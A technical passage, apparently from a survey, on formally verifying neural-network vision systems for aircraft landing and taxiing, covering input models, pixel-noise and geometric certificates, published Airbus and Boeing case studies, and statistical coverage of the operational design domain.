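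Finally, the network determines which pixels a line passes through. It tests whether the line crosses any of the pixel's four sides by comparing signs. ReLUs can do this because two nonzero numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). All the weights are calculated from the geometry, so the network needs no training.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry connected this camera to a small network that controls the aircraft's pitch, and divided the possible views into 4,096 cells. They worked out how much the command could vary within a cell without the aircraft entering an unsafe region. A verifier then checked that the combined network stayed within that limit. This took 76 seconds per cell on average, or roughly 86 hours for all of them. They report that the controller was safe, and give running times for 100 randomly chosen cells and for the first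 500.

This is the only input model here that uses known geometry to derive the image from the aircraft's position. But for each line, it needs 68 units per pixel, which is 17,408 units for a 16 by 16 image and 71 million at the size of the runway image. The paper lists the number of pixels and the absence of image noise among the model's limitations. The model also leaves out grass, taxiways, tyre marks and weather, so a network that works on two clean lines may fail on a real runway.

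### Images from a generative network

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replace the formula with a second network, a generator, that produces the images. Their example is a light aircraft taxiing along a runway, steered by a network that takes 8-by-16-pixel images from a wing camera as input. As in the competition's taxiing benchmark, the generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two free numbers, which here cover variations such as the position of the centreline dashes. They trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images, against another network trained to distinguish its images from the originals.

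Katz and colleagues joined the two networks and split distance and heading into 128 ranges each. They bounded the steering command in all 16,384 cells and followed the aircraft's motion from cell to cell. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a small heading error, the analysis guarantees that it stays on the runway. An aircraft that starts anywhere within 10° of the runway's direction is near the centre after 16 seconds.

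*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) tightens the analysis by treating several time steps together, and in one taxiing case it proves safety where step-by-step analysis fails to. The proof is still about generated images, and the method does not make them more realistic.

The certificate still depends on evidence that the generator can produce the images the camera will see. Katz and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each training image, which exposed a bad generator that produced only views between the centreline dashes. But they compared against the same images the generator had learned from, all from a simulator and from 200 m of one runway. They also narrowed the range of the generator's free numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because it produced flawed images near the ends of the range. That was sensible, but it means they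 adjusted the assumption after seeing the first verification results. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that learned camera models have been tested only on samples and carry no formal guarantee.

Checking the generator for an approval would require new images from real flights, chosen by people who did not train it. If the generator and the perception network were trained on the same images, and none of those images showed haze, the generator cannot produce hazy images and the proof cannot show that they are missing.

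A developer could then allow for the generator's error. If every fresh picture lies within a distance δ of a generated one, the verifier can cover them all by analysing each generated picture with added noise of up to δ. Katz and colleagues leave combining the generator with noise to future work. The developer could support the premise about δ only statistically. If 299 independent fresh pictures all lie within δ of a generated one, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such pictures do. The remaining 1% could amount to eight uncovered pictures per approach, so this would be weak support for anything above a minor failure condition. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established way to model mathematically the range of real images a system might meet.

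### Setting the limits from measurements

A generator is much easier to validate when there is a trusted formula to compare it with. For their wildfire detector, Refaeli and colleagues needed to model how the sensor blurs a distant, point-like fire. The manufacturer supplied a function for this blur and had confirmed in the laboratory that its error was negligible compared with the sensor's noise. The function was too complicated for a verifier, so they trained a small network to approximate it from four inputs: two for position within the pixel, one for the spread caused by manufacturing differences, and one for intensity. On held-out samples, the network's error was also below the noise floor. They still plan to verify the network, because testing on samples cannot rule out a larger error on other inputs.

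The better-justified model was harder to analyse, which shows that a small number of inputs does not guarantee an easy proof. With a limit of four hours per case, the verifier proved 548 of the blur cases, refuted 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. These add up to 2,011, although the description of the experiment gives 1,698.

The developer of the runway camera could collect similar data. The values in this table are assumptions for illustration:

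| Effect | Measurement | Limit in the input model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Repeated pictures of a steady grey card, at each temperature and light level | Standard deviation of 1 grey level, then a radius ε |
| Exposure error | The same card with automatic exposure on | a from 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Lens blur | A point of light at many positions in the picture | One kernel for each part of the picture |
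| Motion blur | Rotation rates in turbulence and exposure times | 10°/s for 20 ms, a streak of about 3 pixels |
| Camera alignment | Mounting tolerance after maintenance | 0.1°, a shift of about 1.5 pixels |

The step from a standard deviation to a radius is easy to get wrong. It might seem that a radius of two standard deviations covers nearly all the noise, since about 95% of values fall inside it. But a certificate applies only if all 3.1 million values do. If the noise follows a normal distribution, rounding aside:

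| Radius in grey levels | Values outside it |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 143,000 in every picture |
| 5 | About 2 in every picture |
| 6 | One in about 160 pictures |
| 7 | One in about 124,000 pictures, or 155 approaches |

A certificate with a radius of two levels would thus cover almost no picture that this camera takes. A radius of seven would cover nearly all of them, but it is close to the eight levels at which the certifiably trained CIFAR-10 networks lost so much accuracy. Real noise makes the choice harder because it grows with brightness, so each pixel needs its own radius, and because a few faulty pixels may deviate more than any normal distribution would predict. If x is itself a single camera picture, it also contains noise, so it typically differs from another picture about 1.4 times as much as a noise-free x would.

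### Rain, glare and displaced thresholds

Measurements of the camera alone do not cover rain on the lens. A drop bends the light over a patch of the image, and the effect depends on the drop's shape. A verifier could let every pixel in a patch take any value, but it would have to repeat this for each place a drop might land. For glare, a developer could add s times a fixed pattern, as in the wildfire analysis, but that would cover only one position of the sun and one pattern of reflections.

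Certificates around pictures of ordinary runway markings do not cover an unfamiliar marking, which is a change in the scene rather than a camera fault. The developer needs pictures of the new marking or has to exclude it from the operational design domain (ODD).

A displaced threshold, where the landing surface starts some way along the pavement, also changes the correct answer. From 3,000 m on a 3° descent, a threshold displaced by 300 m appears about 4 pixels higher than the start of the pavement. The painted stripes that mark it are less than half a pixel high at that distance, so images of a runway with a displaced threshold and one without might differ by only a few dozen grey levels in a few rows. Suppose the requirement puts the lower edge of the box at the threshold, with a tolerance of 3 pixels. A certificate whose input model includes both images would then rule out the correct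 box for one of them, so a larger radius is not always safer.

A monitor may be able to detect some violations of the assumption in flight. Cheng and colleagues recorded the range of values that units near the end of a network took on the training images, based their proof on those ranges, and proposed a monitor that warns when a value falls outside its range. This would catch some unusual images, but a raindrop or a displaced threshold could leave every value within its recorded range.

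### Whether pixel noise describes a real hazard

Critics of pixel-noise certificates say they prove the wrong property. Katz and colleagues observe that noise leaves out lighting and skid marks, and Brückner and Lomuscio point out that it cannot represent motion blur, where each pixel depends on its neighbours. A network can also fail the proof because of noise patterns that hardly ever arise by chance. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake listed defining a realistic class of changes as an open research direction, even though their verifier could handle many sets of changes besides noise.

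The argument for bounding pixel changes is that small errors in pixel values do occur, and the developer needs to know only their size. Rounding, image compression, electrical interference and differences between two cameras of the same model can all produce regular patterns that tests with random noise would miss. A certificate with radius ε covers any combination of these errors that changes each pixel value by at most ε. Justifying ε by measurement is also far easier than validating an image generator.

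The reply is convincing for errors in the sensor and its electronics, if ε comes from measurements and not from whatever radius the verifier could prove. It does not support claims about weather, lighting or unfamiliar runways. An applicant should therefore use a pixel-noise certificate to address a specific hazard, such as interference on the camera's data link, and not to meet a general requirement that the network be robust.

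## What formal analysis has found in aviation vision networks

Airbus, Boeing and Joby Aviation, a maker of electric aircraft, have taken part in formal analyses of vision networks. The networks are prototypes, so no result below has supported an approval. Most of them take pixel values from 0 to 1, but this section gives changes to those values in grey levels out of 255, to allow comparison with earlier examples.

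### Objects near a taxiing aircraft

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) analysed a network that could warn pilots of obstacles on the ground. The images come from an Airbus project that collected video on 400 flights over two years. Each is greyscale, cropped around one object and reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies each image as aircraft, vehicle, person or "negative" (no object). It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%.

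The analysis checked whether the label stays the same throughout the permitted set. Marabou, the verifier Cofer used for collision avoidance, could run for up to 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per image. The noise and brightness analysis timed out on 48 images, so those rows of the table cover 1,097 images, while the contrast rows cover all 1,145.

| Permitted change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
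|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 26 levels | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, 128 levels | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise, 13 levels | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise, 26 levels | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise, 13 levels, with brightness, 102 levels | 69 | 533 | 495 |

The network was least robust to noise. Even if every undecided case turned out to be robust, the network would withstand 26 levels of noise on at most 24% of the images, compared with 98% for a brightness shift of the same size. Noise of 26 levels includes a uniform shift of 26 levels, so every network is at least as robust to a brightness shift as to noise of the same size, and only the size of the gap is specific to this network.

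Elboher and colleagues find the gap somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce sensor noise but cannot control weather or daylight. Their reasoning is fair for a uniform change in light, but not for a shadow across half the image.

The team reduced computation by reusing results. A proof for one combination of noise and brightness change also holds for all smaller amounts, and a counterexample also disproves robustness for all larger amounts. Their program arranges the combinations in a grid and starts with the most noise and the least brightness change. It lowers the noise by one step after a counterexample and raises the brightness change by one step after a proof. Each result settles the rest of a row or column, so the verifier ran about 12 times per image instead of 29. For contrast, which has nine settings, a binary search needed 3.4 runs on average. Reusing results makes the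 verifier's soundness more important, since one false proof would wrongly mark other cells as proven.

An approval authority would want certified accuracy, which counts as failures both the 197 misclassified images and the 48 that the published percentages leave out because their verification did not finish. Certified accuracy is 80% for 26 levels of brightness and 17.5% for 13 levels of noise. The verified property treats every change of label alike, but the authority might want one that distinguishes between errors, because classifying a person as "negative" is more dangerous than classifying a vehicle as an aircraft. A developer could check for the more dangerous error separately, and could probably prove its absence for more images.

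### Runway images from LARD

Airbus had real video for taxiing, but most public research on runways seen during approach relies on *LARD*, the dataset behind the running example. Its first version consists mainly of synthetic views from Google Earth, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. The generator calculates the labels for the synthetic views from the positions of the camera and the runway's corners.

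A wrong corner coordinate produces wrong labels in every picture of that runway. Bougacha and colleagues found that the public database of runway corners is typically a few metres off, and that the imagery providers disagree with one another. An error of 4 m would shift a label by 13 pixels at 280 m. They corrected the coordinates separately for each image source, using straight-down views of each runway threshold. Label errors affect certificates because the verifier takes the label as the true position, so it may prove that the network always gives the wrong answer.

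The first version also covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. The second version includes both. It can also be used to test how well a detector trained on one image source works on others. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, while training on all five sources gave the best average performance.

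### From four intervals to an overlap

The first stage of the runway finder outputs a box, and the earlier requirement limited how many pixels each edge may move. Computer vision researchers more often score a box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = shared area / (true area + predicted area − shared area).

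Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted bounding box matches the true one, from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) showed how to prove that IoU stays above a threshold. Their method first uses linear bound propagation to compute an interval for the position of each side of the predicted box. It then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those intervals can have.

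IoU is not linear, so the verifier cannot treat it as one more layer. It does have a convenient property: moving one side of an overlapping box away from its true position always lowers the IoU. If the side is already outside the true box, moving it further out enlarges the combined area and adds nothing to the shared area. If it is inside, moving it further in removes shared area, and the combined area shrinks by a smaller proportion or not at all. The lowest IoU must therefore occur with every side at one end of its interval. Four sides with two ends each make 16 boxes, and a program can simply check them all. (If the intervals are so wide that opposite sides could cross, the bound is 0.)

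Suppose the true box runs from 10 to 30 pixels across and from 10 to 20 pixels up, so its area is 200. Suppose also that the verifier has shown that each side of the predicted box stays within one pixel of its true position. Three of the 16 boxes are:

| Predicted box | Its area | Shared area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every side 1 pixel inwards | 18 × 8 = 144 | 144 | 0.72 |
| Every side 1 pixel outwards | 22 × 12 = 264 | 200 | 0.76 |
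| Whole box 1 pixel right and 1 up | 20 × 10 = 200 | 171 | 0.75 |

The other 13 also lie above 0.72, so 0.72 is the exact lower bound. A simpler method applies interval arithmetic to each part of the formula. It combines the smallest shared area, 144, with the largest predicted area, 264, and gets 144/(200 + 264 − 144) = 0.45. This bound is too low because no single box has both areas. At a threshold of 0.5, the exact method proves the property, but the simpler one returns "unknown".

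The difference was just as large on runway images. Cohen and colleagues used a small network with three convolutional layers that outputs a single box, which avoids having to choose between candidates. The inputs were synthetic colour images of Reykjavik's domestic airport, viewed from 610 to 2,000 m from the runway and reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. They describe 40 images, but their percentages for noise and brightness correspond to 36. They computed the bounds with Auto-LiRPA, an open-source library that includes CROWN, and used an IoU threshold of 0.5.

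| Permitted change | Proved with the simple IoU bound | Proved with the exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.10 level | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, 0.20 level | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 1.0 level | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, 2.0 levels | 11.1% | 66.7% |

Interval bound propagation through the network proved no robustness properties, regardless of which IoU bound was applied to its output. Computing the exact IoU bound took negligible time compared with running CROWN.

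The noise levels are tiny. A camera that records whole grey levels cannot produce a picture that differs from the original by a tenth of a grey level, so at full resolution the certificate would cover only the original picture. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which can create differences that small, but sensor noise would still usually exceed them.

The results also depended on distance. With a brightness change of half a level, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 on one distant view. This is at least partly because distant runways have smaller boxes. The true boxes had areas from 70 to 706 pixels. If each side can move by two pixels, a box of 22 by 32 keeps an IoU of at least 0.72, but a box of 7 by 10 can fall to 0.26. Cohen and colleagues describe the instability far from the runway as a design flaw, which the developer could address with a safety net around the network or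 with certified training.

An authority would need to know what an IoU of 0.5 means for the landing. A box of the right size can be a third of its width too far to one side and still score 0.5, which is 15 m for a 45 m runway seen straight on. A box that contains the runway but is twice as large also scores 0.5, as does one that cuts off half the runway, but the second stage can find all four corners only in the larger box. A limit on the error of each edge, stricter inwards than outwards, would suit the function better and be easier to prove, because it needs no IoU calculation. Ordinary detectors also meet the 0.5 threshold easily. Bougacha and colleagues trained one whose average precision, a score that falls with missed and false detections, was 0.97 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0.81 at 0.75.

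### Two Boeing systems

Boeing built two networks for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues analysed both with Venus, a complete verifier that encodes the verification problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each ReLU has a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on.

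The first network classifies obstacles ahead of an aircraft as vehicles or people, and reports anything else as a novel object. It has about 100,000 units and takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. Its overall error rate was 30%. Venus at first ran out of memory or time, so the team rewrote it to exploit the fact that each unit in a convolutional layer depends on only a few units in the layer before. They then tested 20 correctly classified images with a limit of two hours each:

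| Noise radius | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 level | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.26 level | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 2.6 levels | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs took about 45 minutes each on average and apply to changes much smaller than one grey level. The counterexamples are the more useful result here. In one, a change of at most 2.6 grey levels made the network label a vehicle as a novel object. Kouvaros and colleagues point out that a developer can add such images to the training set.

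The second network takes eight numbers instead of images. They give the position, heading and speed of a landing aircraft and of another vehicle, and the network uses them to estimate the probability of a collision. The aircraft abandons the landing if this probability exceeds 0.75. Venus answered every query in under a second. For 50 safe situations, no change of up to 1.5 in each input triggered a false alarm. The warning stayed on in 48 of 50 collision cases with changes of up to 0.5, and in 45 with changes of up to 1.5.

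The five failures may not be errors. A large enough change to the vehicle's position or speed can turn a collision into a near miss, in which case withdrawing the warning is correct. When the team varied one input at a time by up to 1, the vehicle's speed caused three failures and each of the other inputs caused only one, which fits that explanation. Before setting the limits, an applicant would have to work out from the physics at what point a change prevents the collision. The applicant would also have to set a separate limit for each sensor instead of using one radius for metres, angles and speeds.

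### Certifying corners and positions

A box alone does not give the aircraft's position, so a second stage marks key points of the runway during landing. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) analysed Boeing networks for this stage in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*. Cohen and colleagues compare those results with their own. The box network was stable on every image with noise up to 0.0002 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the key-point network was stable on every image only up to 0.00000001. Cohen and colleagues take the smaller value for the two stages together. A change that small cannot be recorded in a standard 32-bit number for a pixel brighter than about a quarter of full scale.

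The paper calls this combination naive, and it has a gap. The second network receives an image cropped to the first network's box. If noise moves the box by one pixel, the crop moves too, and the second network's input changes far more than it would from the noise alone. The smaller of the two certified radii is valid for the whole chain only if the crop stays fixed or the second certificate covers every crop that the first network can produce.

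Later work on this stage verifies a different property. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) turns the problem into classification, with a separate check for each key point. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, object that this ignores how errors combine. For example, at 6,000 m the runway is 6.65 pixels wide. If errors move both edges one pixel to the right, the width is unchanged and the distance formula still gives 6,000 m. If they move both edges one pixel outwards, the width becomes 8.65 pixels and the formula gives about 4,600 m. A tolerance of one pixel per corner allows both errors, and a tolerance tight enough to exclude the outward shift also excludes the harmless shift to the right.

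Luo and Liu instead let the developer set linear limits on all the errors together, such as a limit on the change in width. For each key point, their networks produce a heatmap, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the point's position. The method computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce from the permitted pictures, then uses a mixed-integer solver to search the set for heatmaps that break the joint limits. If there are none, the property is proved. If the solver finds any, the result is "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps that no permitted picture would produce. Luo and Liu report that the method still works under strict limits where checking each error separately fails.

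The input model consists of all blends of an original image with a few altered versions. It suits a local change that fades in gradually but not camera movement, because blending an image with a shifted copy produces a double exposure.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) models camera movement with the exact formula for how the image of a flat surface, such as a runway, changes. The paper applies this to a classifier that detects whether the runway is visible, to help the pilot decide whether to continue the approach. The classifier was trained on LARD images without any attempt to make it robust. The verifier Venus certified 1% of the test images for camera rotations of up to 1° and 16% for shifts of up to 10 cm, a distance an airliner at 70 m/s covers in 1.4 milliseconds.

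These figures are lower limits on the network's robustness. The straight-line bounds on each pixel also include images that no camera movement would produce. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy for large movements is to split the range into smaller parts. An authority could conclude that the certificates do not yet support the classifier, but not that the classifier fails on 99% of images when the camera turns by 1°.

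The largest recent analysis relies on search instead of proof. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, examined a full chain at Airbus, in which the corner detector YOLOv8-Pose, trained on LARD 2.0, is followed by a solver that computes the aircraft's position. For each of 100 images, they searched for the roll and contrast that cause the largest position error, and counted an error above 1,000 m as a failure. The chain's median error on 1,000 unaltered images was already about 200 m.

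With up to 10° of added roll and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the search raised the median error above 1,000 m within two seconds per image. This is serious because the ODD allows 10° of roll even close to the runway, although some of the pictures already contained roll, so their total may have exceeded that limit. The median also combines false positions with missed runways, which Theau and Ducoffe recorded as errors of 5,000 m. False positions are more dangerous, so an authority would need the two counted separately.

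A comparison of two search methods is a good argument for proofs. A standard gradient search found too few failures at most distances, even with 45° of roll. A second method, which divides the range of angles into ever smaller pieces, found failures on at least 90% of images with about 15° of roll within 2,600 m of the runway and about 30° farther out. A developer who used only the first method would have reported that the system was robust. The second method narrowed the search to less than a fifth of the range within ten rounds, but this does not certify the rest of the range. The method is guaranteed to find the worst case only if it runs for unlimited rounds and the error changes smoothly with the angle, but the error jumps when the detector loses the runway.

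Other groups seek guarantees for the position itself. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) uses reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every possible output, and *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) builds the guarantee into the estimator's design. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to catch bad positions in flight. It trains a network to estimate how uncertain each key point is, and adapts a consistency check from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs. Four corners give eight coordinates, but a pose has only six numbers, so the check can detect corners that do not fit any real view of the runway, though it would miss corners that perfectly fit the wrong runway.

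### Small networks, few images, small changes

The table lists one or two results from each of the main studies. Percentages are of the images or situations analysed, and undecided cases count as unproved.

| Study | Network and input | Cases | Method and time | Permitted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues | Object classifier, 8,000 ReLUs, 32 × 32 | 1,145 | Marabou, up to 6.25 h per query | Noise, 13 levels; brightness, 26 levels | 21% proved; 94% proved |
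| Cohen and colleagues | Runway box, 3 convolutional layers, 256 × 256 | 36 | CROWN and exact IoU bound | Noise, 0.1 level; brightness, 1 level | 97% proved; 94% proved |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | Obstacle classifier, 100,000 units, 255 × 255 | 20 | Venus, up to 2 h per image | Noise, 0.03 level; noise, 0.26 level | 100% proved; 30% proved |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | Collision predictor, 8 inputs | 100 | Venus, under 1 s | 1.5 in every input | 95% proved |
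| Durand and colleagues | Runway visibility classifier | LARD test images | Venus | Shift, 10 cm; rotation, 1° | 16% proved; 1% proved |
| Theau and Ducoffe | YOLOv8-Pose and position solver | 100 | Search, 2 s per image | Roll, 10°, with contrast, 0.7 to 1.4 | Median error over 1,000 m, no proof |

Only the taxiing study proved anything for noise of more than one grey level, and its images have just 1,024 input values. The two networks with nearly 200,000 input values have certificates for only a fraction of a level. The tasks and tools differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with the earlier observation that bounds loosen as the input grows. For the camera with a noise standard deviation of one level, a useful radius was about seven levels, which is 70 times the radius at which the box network did well.

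The choice of images is a bigger problem than the number, because a developer with more computers can analyse more images. The runway-box results come from one airport in clear weather and cover less than a quarter of the ODD's range of distances. Kouvaros et al. and Elboher et al. analysed only images that the network had classified correctly. This is reasonable for studying robustness, but it means the results don't reflect error rates of 30% and 15% respectively.

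Studies since 2025 have moved towards realistic image changes and complete landing systems, but the evidence has become weaker as the systems have grown. The full YOLOv8 chain has been searched for failures but not proved robust, and the camera-movement proofs succeed on few images. Training may be part of the problem. Durand and colleagues set no robustness goal for their network, and Cohen and colleagues left certified training of a runway detector to future work. The exact IoU bound from Cohen and colleagues can be computed quickly enough to use in such training, so a developer could test whether a runway network gains as much from certified training as the small photograph classifiers did, and how much accuracy it loses.

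## From certified images to coverage of the operating conditions

A certificate covers the neighbourhood of one image, but the applicant needs a claim about every image the camera could take within the ODD. A certificate for changes of up to two grey levels doesn't even cover the next image from the same approach. At 70 m/s and ten images a second, the aircraft moves 7 m between images. At 3,000 m from the threshold, this shifts each side of the runway by about 0.016 pixels, enough to change a pixel on the border between bright concrete and grass by just over two grey levels. At 280 m, each side shifts by almost two pixels, and a border pixel can change by 150 levels.

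To close this gap, a developer can try to prove the property everywhere in the ODD, or can treat the certified images as a sample and draw a statistical conclusion.

### Proving every cell

The aircraft's position and orientation have six parameters: distance, sideways angle, descent path angle, pitch, roll and yaw. Dividing each range into 20 parts gives 20⁶, or 64 million, cells. At one second per proof, one computer would need about two years and a thousand would need 18 hours, which an aircraft programme could afford.

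However, cells of that size are too large for current verifiers. Each spans 3° of roll, a twentieth of the range, whereas the runway visibility classifier described earlier could be certified on only 1% of images for rotations of up to 1°. Cells 0.1° wide in roll, pitch and yaw would raise the total to about 460 billion cells, which would take 14,600 years of computing to verify.

Accounting for light and weather would take about four more parameters, such as the sun's height and direction, visibility and exposure. If each were divided into 20 parts, the 64 million cells would become 10 trillion. Katz and colleagues say this exponential growth is why nobody can divide the space of images itself into cells. The 260 airports pose a different problem, because each runway has its own surroundings and no formula converts one runway's surroundings into another's.

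Exhaustive proof works best when the inputs are few and physical. The taxiing analysis by Katz and colleagues needed only 16,384 cells because it tracked two quantities, distance from the centreline and heading error. It counted a cell as safe only if no sequence of possible movements from that cell led off the runway. The remaining cells were inconclusive because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go. Some were probably unsafe, since they covered positions near the runway's edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

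An analysis can also leave states unresolved when it covers only two physical quantities. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of a car's emergency braking, which divided the distance to the obstacle and the speed into a 100 by 100 grid. A generative network supplied the camera images, as in the taxiing study. The analysis left 38% of the state space unresolved.

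### What a sample of certified images supports

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 test images independently from the pictures the camera will take in service, and that the network is correct and certified on 920 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits how far the true share can lie below the observed one. With 95% confidence,

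certified accuracy ≥ 0.92 − √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.92 − 0.039 = 0.881.

So, with 95% confidence, the network is correct and stays correct under every permitted change for at least 88.1% of the pictures in service. At most one such sample in 20 would give a bound that is too high. An exact binomial calculation gives a slightly better bound, about 90.4%, but Hoeffding's inequality also applies to averages of fractions, which appear in the next calculation.

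The other 11.9% includes images that the network classifies correctly but the verifier cannot certify, so it is not a failure rate, and using it in a failure calculation requires further argument.

For rare failures, the developer needs far more tests. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. Showing a rate below one in a billion therefore takes about three billion tests, or about 4.7 billion if one of them fails. If each test is a landing, 100 aircraft that each land five times a day would need over 16,000 years to complete three billion tests.

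The same formula applies to cells. With a trusted model of how the runway looks from each position, a developer could pick 1,000 of the 64 million cells at random and try to prove the property for each one. If every proof succeeded, the developer could say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the cells lack the property. This would take 17 minutes instead of the two years needed to check every cell, but up to 192,000 cells could still contain a failure.

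### Correlated and unrepresentative images

These calculations assume that the images are independent. Pictures from one approach share a runway, the light and any dirt on the lens, so the network tends to succeed or fail on all of them together. If the 1,000 images came from ten approaches, with 100 from each, the developer should count ten observations. Each is the share of one approach's images that are correct and certified. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

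0.92 − √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 10)) = 0.92 − 0.387 = 0.533.

The guaranteed share drops from 88% to 53% with the same images and proofs. It would be about 81% if the images were spread evenly over 130 randomly chosen airports and each airport were counted once. The error can be larger for rare failures. The camera takes about 800 pictures per approach, so a developer who counts each picture as an independent test could overstate the evidence by a factor of up to 800.

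The test images must also resemble those in service. Suppose 800 of them show the runway from less than 3,000 m, and 784 of these (98%) are correct and certified. The other 200 show it from farther away, and only 136 of these (68%) are correct and certified. The total is again 920. An aircraft at constant speed, however, spends 52% of the approach beyond 3,000 m. The share of images that are correct and certified over a whole approach is then about 82%, well below the supposed minimum of 88.1%. The inequality is correct, but the developer applied it to a test set with too few distant images.

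The developer can correct this by estimating each distance band separately and weighting each result by the time spent in that band. Reweighting does not help with conditions missing from the data. If 5% of approaches are hazy and no test image contains haze, the sample supports no claim about those approaches.

### Breaking the domain into parameters

The developer first needs a list of operating conditions to find out which ones are missing. EASA distinguishes between the operational domain of the whole system and the ODD of the machine-learning constituent, which is the trained model with its input and output processing. The constituent's ODD is more detailed because the developer uses it to choose and check data. It includes the range and distribution of each parameter and how the parameters depend on each other. In the runway example, the permitted roll shrinks from 30° to 10° as the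 aircraft gets closer, so roll and distance can't be specified separately.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, proposes starting with a hierarchy of attributes under three headings: scenery, environment and dynamic elements. Written statements then include or exclude particular ranges. For the runway finder, the result might look like this:

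| Heading | Condition for the system | Parameters for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Paved runway with painted threshold stripes | Width in pixels, contrast of the markings, number of parallel runways |
| Environment | Daylight, visibility above 5 km | Sun height and direction, contrast between runway and grass, haze |
| Dynamic elements | Stabilised approach, other traffic present | Six pose parameters, motion blur, share of the runway hidden by aircraft |

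The step from the middle column to the last takes judgement. A weather report gives visibility in kilometres, but the loss of contrast in the image the network receives also depends on the sun and the camera. The preprint tests its method on collision avoidance, where the inputs are already physical quantities, so the results provide little evidence about camera inputs.

MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) was a two-year study for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells software for analysing neural networks. It examined three applications: speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage on aircraft from photographs, and ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The project's closing presentation, *EASA AI Days High-Level Conference* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), describes the ODD for ACAS Xu as a set of numerical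 ranges, divided into smaller domains to suit 45 model elements. The ODD for damage detection consists of pictures of airframe structures "under acceptable lighting and blur conditions". A developer can divide the numerical ranges into cells, but has to define "acceptable" before anyone can check whether the photographs cover the ODD for damage detection.

### Completeness and representativeness

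EASA requires data to be complete and representative. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), EASA defines a dataset as complete if it covers the ODD to the extent that the data requirements specify, and as representative if its key characteristics are distributed as they are in the actual inputs. EASA applies both criteria to test images as well as training images, whereas the other standards and papers that the consortium compared consider representativeness only for training data.

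EASA also distinguishes three kinds of rare input. An edge case has a rare value of one parameter, such as 29° of roll. A corner case combines at least two parameters in a rare way, such as strong roll with a low sun straight ahead. An outlier lies outside the ODD, such as 40° of roll.

A simple measure of completeness is the share of cells that contain at least one image. A set of 55,000 test images can fill fewer than 0.1% of 64 million cells. A developer could set a weaker requirement that every combination of values for any two parameters appear in at least one image. Six parameters form 15 pairs, each with 400 combinations, so 55,000 images could cover all 6,000 combinations. However, most corner cases with three or more unusual values would remain untested.

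To show that the test images are representative, the developer has to compare their distribution with that of the images seen in operation. In the earlier example, 20% of the test images showed the runway from beyond 3,000 m, compared with 52% of the images taken during an approach. This mismatch in distance is easy to detect because the developer can work out the correct proportion from the aircraft's speed. For haze, glare or worn paint, the developer needs records from real flights.

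Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If haze occurs on 1% of approaches, a representative set of 55,000 images has only 550 hazy ones, too few to cover haze at every distance and sun angle. Adding more hazy images makes the set more complete but less representative. Common indicators can fail to reveal this conflict. For instance, entropy, which measures how evenly images are spread over categories, is highest when half the images are hazy, far above the 1% of approaches where haze occurs.

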